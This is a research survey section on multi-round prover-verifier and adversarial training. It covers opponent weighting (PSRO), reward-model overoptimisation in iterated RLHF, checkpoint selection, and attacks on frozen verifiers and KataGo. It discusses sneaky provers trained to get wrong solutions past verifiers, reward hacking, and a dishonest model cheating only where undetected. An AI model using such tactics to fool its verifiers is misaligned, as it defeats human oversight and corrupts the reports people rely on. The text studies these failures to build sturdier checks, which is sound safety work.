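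### Double oracle and PSRO

Equal weights spend as much training on obsolete opponents as on dangerous ones. The double oracle algorithm computes the weights instead. Each player starts with a few strategies, and the algorithm finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to them. Each player then adds a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, and the process repeats until neither player can improve. In the example with three kinds of error, it could run like this:

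| Step | Verifier's checks | Prover's errors | Share caught at equilibrium | Added next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slips | slips | 100% | misreadings, by the prover |
| 2 | slips | slips, misreadings | 0% | check for misreadings |
| 3 | slips, misreadings | slips, misreadings | 50% | missing steps, by the prover |
| 4 | slips, misreadings | all three | 0% | check for missing steps |
| 5 | all three | all three | 33% | nothing |

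The final mixture uses each check a third of the time, which is the best this verifier can do. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of this family of methods, that double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite game but may have to add every strategy first, as it does here.

A language model has far too many possible strategies to list, and nobody can compute an exact best response to one. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced the exact best response with reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), works as follows:

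1. Start with one policy for each player.
2. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn at random from the other player's current mixture.
3. Add the new policies to the players' sets.
4. Play the new pairings and record the average payoffs in a table.
5. Compute new mixtures from the table, and return to step 2.

The rule in step 5 determines which algorithm results. Equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. Putting all the weight on the newest finished policy gives iterated best response, in which each player trains only against the latest opponent. Lanctot and colleagues also include the case where both players learn at the same time, which puts all the weight on the opponent still in training.

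Fictitious play ignores how good past opponents are when weighting them, so it can keep producing the same response. A response to an equilibrium mixture can fail against opponents that the equilibrium never uses. As a compromise, Lanctot and colleagues gave every past policy at least γ/n of the weight, where n is the number of policies and γ is a constant. In a small poker game, γ = 0.4 brought a parallel version of PSRO closest to equilibrium. With five policies, this value would give each policy at least 8% of the weight.

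The results do not show that one weighting is best. In two-player poker, PSRO and its parallel version approached equilibrium faster at first than a method based on fictitious play, but the fictitious-play method ended up closer. Against a set of fixed opponents, PSRO and its parallel version earned more. In a laser-tag game, drawing from the whole population usually worked better with unfamiliar partners than playing only the newest policy.

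Prover-verifier training could use the same method. After four rounds there are four verifiers and four sneaky provers, and testing all 16 pairings would take much less computation than training another prover. The results would show which old provers still fool the recent verifiers, and those provers should have more weight in the next verifier's data.

### Wolf and colleagues' controlled comparison

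The best controlled evidence on these choices comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a reward model learns which responses people prefer, and a policy (the model in training) learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Wolf and colleagues repeated this process for four rounds and compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

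The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter model labelled the better one in each pair. The team trained a new reward model from the same starting point every time, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They used the 7-billion-parameter model to measure true quality, the "gold" score, on 2,000 held-out instructions. They ran one configuration with four random seeds and the rest with eight.

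The experiment compared three rules for choosing the reward model's training data: keep only the latest round's comparisons, pool the comparisons from all rounds so far, or sample from every round while keeping the total no larger than one round's data. The policy restarted from its base in every round of this comparison. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 from the starting policy. Beyond about 200, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while the fourth-round scores stayed positive under all three rules.

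Most of the benefit of pooling probably came from having more data rather than more varied opponents. By the fourth round, the pool was four times as large as the latest round's data. The fixed-size sample, which added variety without adding data, did only slightly better than the latest round alone. This small difference is less certain because only the latest-data configuration had four seeds. In the prover-verifier game, Kirchner and colleagues keep the number of solutions per problem fixed, so their mixture corresponds to the sample and not to the pool.

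Wolf and colleagues also tried carrying over the old reward models. They trained the policy on the average score of all the reward models so far, on the lowest score, or on the score from a single model made by averaging their weights. With the 70-million-parameter models, the averaging methods did about as well as using the newest reward model alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, training on the average or lowest score improved substantially and came close to pooling by the fourth round. This is the closest evidence on training a prover against several past verifiers, and it suggests that the verifiers have to be fairly good before combining them helps.

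Restarting from the base policy each round was the most robust option. A policy carried on from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies trained on the same kind of sampled data but restarted each round improved every time. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the carried-on policy's outputs, which after so much training had become too uniform for it to recover by exploring.

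A compromise is to start each round from weights partway between the previous round's starting and final weights. Average performance improved steadily but did not catch up with restarting, and runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. The method worked better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect it might match or overtake restarting after more rounds.

Even the best combination, pooled data with a restarted policy, left some overoptimisation after four rounds, and the gains shrank after the third. Average scores understated the problem, because when the team compared the full distributions of the reward model's scores and the gold scores, the two diverged again in every round once the policy had changed enough.

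There is also no general reason to expect enough rounds to remove the problem. Wolf and colleagues draw on the theory of performative prediction, which studies models that change the data they later receive. A reward model is stable if retraining it on the outputs of a policy optimised against it produces the same reward model. One theorem guarantees steady convergence to a stable model if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Training with PPO generally breaks this condition, because a slightly different reward model can have a very different best policy.

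### How far this carries over to provers and verifiers

The result on restarting the policy should apply fairly well to Kirchner and colleagues' provers, which also learn by PPO from an imperfect learned score. A sneaky prover that has settled on one trick could get stuck in the same way. The closest match is iterative goodharting, which also uses only the learned score as its reward.

The results on data call for more caution. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the same policy wrote both responses in each pair, so recognising the author could not reveal which response was better. In the two-role game, keeping old solutions also keeps the old clues to which role wrote them, and these experiments could not have detected that problem.

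The scale also differed. The smaller reward model had about a sixth as many parameters as the policy, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' main verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The gold score was another model's rating of open-ended answers, while a maths answer is right or wrong. A verifier might gain more from new data when its labels are that clean, but the experiment cannot show whether it does.

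### Equal and doubling weights

Kirchner and colleagues give each trained prover an equal share of the data, which resembles fictitious play. Kim and Lee weight round i in proportion to 2ⁱ, so each round counts twice as much as the one before. The table shows how different rules would divide the data among an original prover and four trained ones.

| Rule | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Effective number |
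|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Equal | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5 |
| Doubling | 3% | 6% | 13% | 26% | 52% | 2.8 |
| Half latest, half history | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 3.2 |

The last column is 1/Σwᵢ², a common measure of how many sources a mixture effectively contains. With doubling weights it never exceeds 3, however many rounds there are. After round 5, the solutions from round 1 make up 17% of the data under equal weights but only 3% under doubling weights, so with doubling the verifier may forget how to catch a trick that appeared only in round 1.

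But doubling also shrinks the share of early solutions with obvious giveaways and puts more weight on recent provers, whose mistakes tend to be subtler. Neither team reports how its verifier would have done with the other's weighting, so it is unclear which effect matters more.

Kirchner and colleagues tuned their proportions at one verifier size, judging them by whether the verifier's robustness rose from round to round. The rise at that size is therefore somewhat less impressive than it looks, and the improvement at other sizes is better evidence.

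### A solver that stays the same

Resetting the prover between rounds discards whatever maths it learned. Lanctot and colleagues describe the same problem in PSRO, where each new policy may have to relearn basic skills.

Kim and Lee largely avoid this problem by separating the solver from the translator. Each round trains a fresh translator and a fresh verifier, but the mathematical ability stays in the frozen solver, so a reset discards only what the translator has learned about explaining. They store the old translations for the verifier's data, so they only need to generate new ones from the latest translator.

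For a faithful translation, let v′ be the verifier's score after rescaling the scores in its batch to have mean 0 and variance 1. The reward is

- v′ if the translation keeps the solver's answer, v′ > 0 and the answer is correct
- −v′ if the translation keeps the solver's answer, v′ > 0 and the answer is wrong
- −2 otherwise

The sign change in the second case presumably discourages convincing translations of wrong answers, but its effect is limited. With four translations in a batch, v′ cannot exceed √3, or about 1.73, so even the most convincing translation of a wrong answer gets a higher reward than the −2 for an unconvincing one. A translation of a wrong answer gets the highest reward when its score is just above the batch average.

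On 1,024 test problems, the faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy of 56.9% almost equalled the solver's 57.0%. Accuracy in the ordinary game was 22.3%, but this gap probably overstates the benefit of separating the two jobs, because the solver was trained for correctness alone for eight passes while the ordinary prover had to learn maths and persuasion together. Kim and Lee add that the ordinary prover might have done better if it could reason before writing its solution. Starting the ordinary prover from the trained solver's weights would be a fairer comparison.

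It is also unclear how much easier the translations are to check. In one sample, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The faithful translator's solution from round 8 is short and tidy, but it goes from 3 × 42 = 126 to the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution contains the same calculation and gives the answer as 126. A reader would have to do the missing addition to tell which solution is right, though this is only one example.

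### Replaying old outputs to a critic

Several recent methods alternate quickly between updating a policy and updating a critic, and keep the weights of both. The critic can then retain what it learned from earlier versions of the policy, but a neural network tends to forget what it no longer trains on. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) therefore takes half of the critic's examples from the current batch and half from everything the policy has written so far.

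*Right in the Right Way* (2026) also splits the data evenly between recent and historical outputs. The historical half comes from a "reservoir", a roughly uniform random sample of all earlier outputs. The standard way to maintain a reservoir of N outputs is to add the t-th output with probability N/t, replacing one chosen at random. Every output so far then has the same chance of being in the reservoir, which never grows beyond N. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses accumulated examples too, and updates the critic several times for each policy update so that the critic doesn't lag behind the policy.

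These critics learn to distinguish the policy's outputs from human or expert ones, so they are meant to recognise the author. *Right in the Right Way* restricts the critic to policy outputs that pass a correctness check, so that it cannot succeed just by spotting obvious mistakes. A verifier meant to judge correctness could instead use authorship as a shortcut, so replayed solutions need the same balancing within each role as new ones.

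In each of the five rounds in *TraceForge*, the generator writes 5,000 reasoning traces. Those that fool the critic are added to the critic's training data, and the rest go into preference pairs for training the generator. This concentrates the critic's training on its mistakes. A verifier of correctness would also need some convincing correct solutions in its training data, or it could learn to reject any convincing solution.

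Replay can also help the model that writes the solutions. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), a policy was trained on replays of its own past successes. In seven of eight settings, this reduced how much ability it lost and never regained, and in all eight it raised the share of prompts on which the policy steadily improved. A prover that carries its weights forward might benefit too, but replaying solutions that an old verifier rated highly could also bring back old exploits. Replaying only correct solutions would remove the sneaky prover's tricks, but not phrasing that the old verifier scored too highly.

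### New labels for harder proofs

A verifier cannot learn from old solutions about mistakes that no prover has made yet, so new solutions need labels. Labelling is easy for school maths because a program can check the final answer. A proof has no final answer to compare, so someone has to judge the argument.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a prover and a verifier on 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. For each proof, the verifier wrote an analysis that listed problems and ended with a score s′, and it earned a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score. With this reward alone, a verifier could invent flaws and still earn full reward by giving the right score. So they also trained a meta-verifier on expert ratings to judge whether the listed problems were real, and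 multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy.

As the prover improved, its proofs became harder to judge, and labelling them by hand took longer. Shao and colleagues automated the work with this procedure:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a problem, and a majority of several checks decides whether the analysis is valid.
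3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score given, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

In the last two rounds this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Running many analyses can catch a flaw that a single analysis would miss. If each analysis has an independent 5% chance of finding a flaw, 64 analyses will all miss it only 4% of the time. But if the chance is 1%, they will all miss it 53% of the time, and if the verifier cannot detect the flaw at all, more analyses will not help. When every analysis misses the flaw, the proof enters the training data as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept the flaw.

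These labels are therefore less independent of the verifier than a check against known answers. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but give no figures. The finished system's results are stronger evidence. Mathematicians graded its competition proofs and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The remaining blind spots evidently did not prevent very good proofs, at least on problems of that kind and with a great deal of computation spent on checking.

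Shao and colleagues also carry weights forward. In each round the prover starts from the newly trained verifier, and from the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that combines the previous round's proving and checking abilities. A prover that begins as a copy of its verifier probably shares its blind spots, which could make them easier to exploit. The method worked, but the team did not compare it with resetting the models, so it is unclear whether carrying weights forward is better. The answer may depend on the state of the model at the end of the round. Wolf and colleagues carried forward a policy that had already overoptimised, and they conclude that stopping early matters more when the weights are not reset.

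## When to stop a round, and when to stop adding rounds

Early stopping is simplest when a single model trains on fixed data, because researchers can test each saved checkpoint on held-out examples and keep the best. In prover-verifier training, the helpful prover, the sneaky prover and the verifier may each perform best at a different time, so there may be no single checkpoint that suits all three.

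Even with a single model, choosing a checkpoint can improve accuracy very little. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that the best and worst checkpoints in a typical fine-tuning run differed by 3.5 percentage points in accuracy. But the checkpoint that was most accurate on about 300 held-out maths examples beat the final checkpoint by only 0.01 points on new problems, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss scored 0.70 points below the final one.

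### Robustness can peak and then fall

Stopping early can matter much more when a model trains against an attacker. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, studied adversarial training, which teaches an image classifier to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. The method looks for weights θ that solve

min_θ Σᵢ max_δ ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ )

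where f_θ is the classifier, xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its correct label, ℓ is the loss, and δ is the attacker's change, which must stay within a set size. At each step, the attacker looks for a harmful δ for the current model, and the model then learns from the altered image.

In Rice and colleagues' main example, the classifier's error under attack fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling throughout. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four image datasets. On ImageNet, one of the four, further training raised the error from 62.7% to 85.5%. Stopping the standard method early gave an error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% from a newer algorithm that many had considered a substantial improvement. None of the other remedies they tried did better on its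 own than early stopping.

Later work shows that the size of the effect depends on the set-up. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports more severe overfitting when the attacker can make larger changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a version of adversarial training in which the attacker and the classifier optimise separate objectives. In that version, the last checkpoint is about as robust as the best one.

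Accuracy on unaltered images can miss a loss of robustness. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), classifiers that had lost robustness on certain images still labelled the unaltered versions correctly. Accuracy under the attack used in training can miss it too. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier against one type of attack. Between the best and last checkpoints, its accuracy under that attack barely changed (43.9% to 43.7%), and its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 78.0% to 85.7%. But its accuracy fell from 10.2% to 6.0% under a second type of attack that wasn't used in training, although it rose slightly under a third.

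A verifier might lose robustness during its own training phase in a similar way, though the comparison is loose because a verifier trains on a fixed collection of solutions, not on fresh attacks at every step. Kirchner and colleagues give the verifier the same amount of training in every round, and Kim and Lee give it four passes through the data, so in both cases training would continue even if robustness fell. Accuracy on held-out solutions might not reveal the loss. A better check would be to run a short attack on several checkpoints of the same verifier.

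### Rules for ending the prover's phase

The two teams use several rules to end the prover's phase of a round:

| Training run | The prover stops training when |
|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues, SRC reward | the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones |
| Same team, CGC reward | the same condition holds and the sneaky prover's accuracy is below 5% |
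| Same team, verifier score as the only reward | the prover's accuracy averages below 20% over the last 80 steps |
| Same team, other runs | 4,000 or 8,000 steps have passed |
| Kim and Lee, translators | the sneaky translator's average score passes the faithful one's on problems the solver got right, or after eight passes through the data |

The rules that compare the two roles average scores over many problems. Under the pairwise loss, these averages are meaningful only because a penalty centres the scores.

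A verifier can give correct and incorrect solutions the same average score and still tell them apart on most problems. Suppose the correct solution scores 1 point higher on 80% of problems, and the incorrect one scores 4 points higher on the other 20%. The averages are equal, so the round ends, but the verifier still ranks the two solutions correctly on four problems out of five. Counting how often the incorrect solution outscores the correct one on the same problem would avoid this.

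The comparison also doesn't measure how often the sneaky prover is wrong. A sneaky prover that was right 90% of the time but made a few very convincing mistakes could satisfy the SRC rule. The 5% condition in the CGC runs rules this out. In practice, the sneaky prover's accuracy under SRC fell below 10%.

Kirchner and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between rounds stopped early by one of these criteria and rounds of fixed length, so the exact stopping rule probably has little effect on the broad pattern of training. It could still affect which helpful prover the team ends up with, since provers could differ by a few points in accuracy without changing that pattern.

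None of the rules measures legibility, and the team knows of no principled way to stop early for it. One obstacle is that measuring legibility takes many human judgements. Their main human study used 75 contractors and nearly 16,000 judgements to compare a handful of checkpoints. They tested the legibility of the prover trained only for correctness at just two points, after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. Repeating such a study every few hundred steps would be impractical, so a stopping rule for legibility would need a cheaper substitute for human readers.

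### Collecting failures while keeping a good prover

Except for the fixed lengths, these rules continue a round until the verifier fails. This helps train the next verifier, because its training data would otherwise contain no examples of the tricks that make the current one fail.

But the helpful prover is the same network, and by then its accuracy has begun to slip. Kirchner and colleagues still used the last checkpoint of each round when they tested the helpful prover's solutions on people and on the verifier. This choice may therefore explain part of the legibility tax, though probably only a small part, since accuracy dropped only slightly. The later checkpoint has also had more time to adapt its writing to one verifier's mistakes.

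The simplest solution is to save checkpoints throughout the round, so that the next verifier can train on sneaky solutions from late checkpoints while people use a helpful prover from an earlier one. The team's score-only runs already do the first part, drawing the verifier's new data from checkpoints across the whole round.

Training the helpful and sneaky provers as separate networks would let each stop at its own best point. It would require more computation, and the sneaky prover might find it harder to copy the helpful prover's style. That copying is one of the safeguards against a private convention. The final round has no next verifier to train, so there is less reason to continue once the helpful prover has peaked.

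### A worked example

The numbers in this log of one round are invented. The held-out verifier was not used to train the prover. The last three columns are average verifier scores.

| Step | Helpful accuracy | Sneaky accuracy | Training verifier, helpful correct | Training verifier, sneaky incorrect | Held-out verifier, helpful correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 37% | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
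| 1,000 | 48% | 24% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2,000 | 54% | 14% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 58% | 9% | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 4,000 | 57% | 6% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 55% | 4% | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

If a round stops when the verifier first scores the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions above the helpful prover's correct ones, it stops at step 5,000. The helpful prover is most accurate at step 3,000, and the held-out verifier gives that prover's correct solutions their highest scores at step 2,000.

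The two verifiers may use different scales, so only changes within a column are meaningful. From step 2,000 to step 5,000, the training verifier's score for correct helpful solutions rises by 0.9, while the held-out verifier's score falls by 0.8. The most likely explanation is that the prover is learning habits that only the training verifier overrates. This doesn't show up in accuracy, which is almost the same at both steps (54% and 55%).

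The best checkpoint to keep depends on how people will use the prover. If they will accept an answer only when an independent verifier also accepts it, the measure to compare is the share of problems on which the prover is right and that verifier accepts the solution. Suppose the held-out verifier accepts 84% of the correct solutions at step 2,000, 80% at step 3,000 and 62% at step 5,000. The shares are then 45%, 46% and 34%, so steps 2,000 and 3,000 are about equally good and step 5,000 is much worse. A full comparison would also count the incorrect solutions the held-out verifier accepts, since a prover could raise its scores just by sounding more persuasive.

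Step 5,000 provides the most valuable data for the next verifier because it is the only step at which the sneaky prover has clearly won.

### Detecting or delaying overoptimisation

Another possible warning signal, besides a second verifier, is a statistical detector that looks for outliers among the policy's responses in the reward model's internal representation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses such a detector to choose when to stop training. With GPT-4 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model stopped this way won substantially more comparisons than without early stopping. It also did better than a model trained with a KL penalty. A prover-verifier version would need testing, because a sneaky prover that learns to write like the helpful one may produce few outliers.

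Another approach is to correct the reward during training so that the run can last longer. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they trained against the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising, but results on external benchmarks eventually fell. In their method, a language model periodically reads the policy's outputs and writes penalties for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to reward. A judge then applies the penalties to every output. With this method, they could train for longer and got better results on the external benchmarks.

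In a prover-verifier game, such penalties could protect the helpful prover but might also remove the failures that the next verifier needs to train on. Someone would have to save examples of each bad habit before penalising it. The penalties might still be needed after the verifier is retrained on those examples, since Baldo and colleagues found that their method still helped after they had retrained the reward model on the habits the method had uncovered.

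### How many rounds to run

Later rounds tend to add less. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, progress levelled off after three rounds. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that language models trained repeatedly on attacks against them improved for longer. On several tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% over five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

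The later gains can still matter. If attempts are independent, an attacker who succeeds 20% of the time needs five attempts per success on average, and one who succeeds 5% of the time needs 20. Whether this difference is worth the extra rounds depends on how many attempts an attacker will get. Larger models in the same study needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total.

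In prover-verifier training, a natural signal for when to stop adding rounds is steps-to-exploit, the number of steps a prover needs to beat the verifier. If this number stops rising, another round is probably adding little. If the prover can't beat the verifier at all, the next verifier has no new successful tricks to learn from. Kim and Lee ended their reproduction of the original game at round 4 for this reason.

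The signal can be misleading over a few rounds. In the CGC runs it fell at first and recovered later, so stopping at the first fall would have ended training too soon. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes nine rounds of training a Go-playing program against successive attackers. The attacker's win rate climbed faster in round 9 than in rounds 5, 6 and 8, so finding a successful attack did not take steadily longer as the rounds went on.

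Steps-to-exploit also depends on the attacker. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation it took to make language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters break their safety rules. Larger models took 20 times as much computation to break with one attack method but only 2.8 times as much with another, and the attacks' success rates were similar across sizes. An attack that needs more computation is therefore not necessarily less likely to succeed in the end.

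A verifier can seem to need no more rounds only because the attacker is weak. In Kim and Lee's reproduction, the sneaky prover shared its weights with the helpful one, and they trained both with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, at its smallest setting, rank 1. They had reason to think this was enough for reinforcement learning, but a separate attacker with more trainable weights might still have fooled the round 4 verifier.

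The attack budget also limits what steps-to-exploit can measure. Kirchner and colleagues capped their separate attacks at 8,000 steps, and after round 0 none of them beat verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Every result was then "more than 8,000", so steps-to-exploit could not show whether another round had helped.

One remedy is to report the success rate at several budgets. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* expresses an attack's budget as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain the target model. In one example, the success rate of an attack using a millionth of that compute fell from 50% to less than 10% after a small amount of adversarial training. Figures like these let researchers compare rounds even when no attack reaches a fixed success threshold.

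Strong attacks take a lot of compute, which limited the number of rounds in the Go study. A team with a fixed amount of compute therefore has to choose between training another round and attacking the current verifier for longer. If no attack has beaten the verifier yet, the longer attack seems better, because it can show whether there is still a weakness to train on.

### Choosing a checkpoint with the test used to report it

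A test used to choose a checkpoint tends to overstate how good that checkpoint is. Chang and colleagues measured this by splitting their test problems in half and choosing the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half. It was 1.33 points more accurate than the final checkpoint on that half, but only 0.05 points more accurate on the other.

Noise alone can produce such a gap. Suppose K checkpoints are equally good, and the measured accuracy of each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest measurement then exceeds the true accuracy by no more than

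σ · √(2 ln K)

With 1,000 test problems and an accuracy of 58%, σ is about 1.6 percentage points. Saving a checkpoint every 400 steps over 8,000 steps gives 20 checkpoints, so the bound is about 3.8 points. In the worked example, the helpful prover's accuracy fell 3 points from its peak, which could be hard to distinguish from noise.

The real bias is usually much smaller than the bound, partly because checkpoints from the same run make many of the same mistakes. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the bias on 58 classification datasets, choosing among different models rather than checkpoints. The bias grew from 0.11 points with two candidates to 0.27 with 80, while the formula gave 1.30. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested early stopping on 2,047 tabular datasets. Using the test data to decide when to stop raised the reported ROC AUC by 0.008 on average, and raised it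 in 76% of the datasets. The part of such bias that comes from noise shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so quadrupling the test set halves it.

Avoiding the bias need not raise test error much. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint. That checkpoint had a test error under attack of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

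When data is too scarce to set aside, repeated splitting can help. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) had only 100 evaluation prompts. It chose a checkpoint on each of 200 splits, reported the one that won most often, and checked that results on the unused prompts matched the reported ones. In one setting it reported step 25 even though step 125 had won more often, because the model's answers at step 25 were more comprehensive.

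The same bias can arise with held-out models. Using a held-out verifier to pick the checkpoint favours a prover that happens to suit that verifier, so the verifier's scores will overstate how well the same solutions would do with other verifiers. Likewise, using an attack to decide when to stop adding rounds favours a verifier that withstands that particular attack. The final test therefore needs a verifier and an attacker that were not used in training or in either choice.

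## What tests with new attackers and new judges have found

Anil and colleagues tested whether a verifier really checks solutions by freezing it and then giving the prover more resources. A verifier that has only learned to rely on a cue in its partner's messages should fail this test, because the prover can stop giving the cue and the verifier can no longer adapt.

### Frozen verifiers on toy tasks

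Anil and colleagues attacked each frozen verifier in two ways. In one, they trained its prover for another 500 steps, by which point the prover had nearly converged. In the other, they took the message the prover had produced and adjusted it directly to raise the verifier's score for "yes". For comparison, they ran the same attacks on verifiers that had trained with a cooperative prover, one trained to help the verifier answer correctly.

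| Task | Prover in training | Result after more prover training | Result after direct changes to messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a bit | always argues for "yes" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Guessing a bit | cooperative | 0 | 0 |
| FindThePlus | always argues for "yes" | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| FindThePlus | cooperative | 0 | 0 |

The paper's captions call these figures specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. Its tables label the same figures precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, but that can't be right for the cooperative verifiers. They accepted every true claim, and half of the claims were true, so their precision would be 0.5 even if they accepted everything. Specificity fits, because the cooperative verifiers accepted every false claim once a prover tried to deceive them.

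The near-perfect scores in the other rows show that the game can produce a verifier that withstands these attacks, but they overstate how reliably it does so. On the bit task, the team trained until the verifier passed the frozen test. On FindThePlus, the team used the same kind of test to choose which checkpoint from its best run to report. Both attacks also start from what the trained prover does, so they could miss a very different kind of false proof.

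### Attackers without a helpful role

A solution in English is harder to attack by direct adjustment because it is made of separate words, not numbers that an optimiser can change slightly. Kirchner and colleagues instead trained new provers as attackers. These provers did not share weights with a helpful prover, so weight sharing could not slow them down.

The team attacked verifiers from five rounds of training with the SRC reward, and used three rewards for the attackers:

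| Attacker's reward | What training favours | The attack succeeds when |
|---|---|---|
| SRC | wrong solutions that are more convincing than the attacker's other attempts | 95% of answers are wrong, and the wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones |
| CGC | being wrong first, then being convincing | the same conditions hold |
| Verifier score alone | being convincing, whether right or wrong | accuracy falls below 20% |

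The attackers had 8,000 steps, twice as many as the prover had in each training round, but after round 0 they never beat the verifiers that had a hundredth of the prover's compute. The SRC attacker and the score-only attacker could still exploit verifiers that had a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4, although successful attacks generally took longer in later rounds.

Under the SRC and CGC conditions, the extra time could come from a more convincing helpful prover rather than a better verifier, because the attacker has to match the scores of the helpful prover from the same round. The score-only attack doesn't have this problem, because its success depends only on accuracy. It also took longer in later rounds, so the verifiers probably did improve.

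All three conditions use averages over many problems. An attacker that fooled the verifier completely on one problem in ten and failed on the rest would probably not count as successful. That could matter because a dishonest model might cheat only on problems where it expects to go undetected.

The attackers were also similar to the provers used in training. They came from the same model family, were trained with the same algorithm and worked on the same kind of problem. Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete" and recommend adding standard attacks from adversarial robustness research, including some that use the verifier's weights.

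The team's score-only game shows the risk of relying on one type of attack. Its verifiers generally became harder to fool for provers trained on the score alone. But when the team attacked two sizes of these verifiers with provers trained on the SRC and CGC rewards, robustness rose over the rounds in only some cases.

### Nine rounds of defence in Go

The most thorough evidence on new attackers comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which is far better than any human player. The main attack gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, called a cyclic group, that it wrongly evaluates as safe from capture. The attacking program otherwise plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without computer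 help.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested whether repeated training could remove this weakness. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, and the team then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. The team then tested it against two attackers that it had not trained against:

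| Attacker | Compute, as a share of the final defender's | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker from round 9, which continued from earlier rounds | 26% | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| New attacker, which had never met the intermediate defenders | under 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 visits |

Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play. With little search, the final defender was no harder to exploit than the original KataGo, and the new attacker learned to beat it with less compute than the first attacker had needed against the original. But the nine rounds of training did help when KataGo searched more. At 4,096 visits, the new attacker's win rate stalled at 4%, while the original attack had won 97% of games against the original KataGo.

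The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their own defenders, but the round 9 attacker beat those defenders too. The team concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training, so their poor results were not good evidence of progress. The sneaky prover in round 4 of Kim and Lee's reproduction may also have got stuck, since it never caught up with the helpful prover.

Other defences also failed. KataGo's developer had added hand-written positions based on the attack to its normal training. A new attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits. The team built another Go program on a different type of neural network, and an adapted attacker beat it in 78% of games. The published version of the study concludes that none of the defences withstood attackers trained against them.

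Most of the successful attacks still used cyclic groups. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a blog post about the study, KataGo's developer advised against reading much into which variant an attacker happens to find. Human players find the variants about equally easy to handle. Despite seeing many examples, KataGo had learned to resist the variants it was trained on without learning the general principle.

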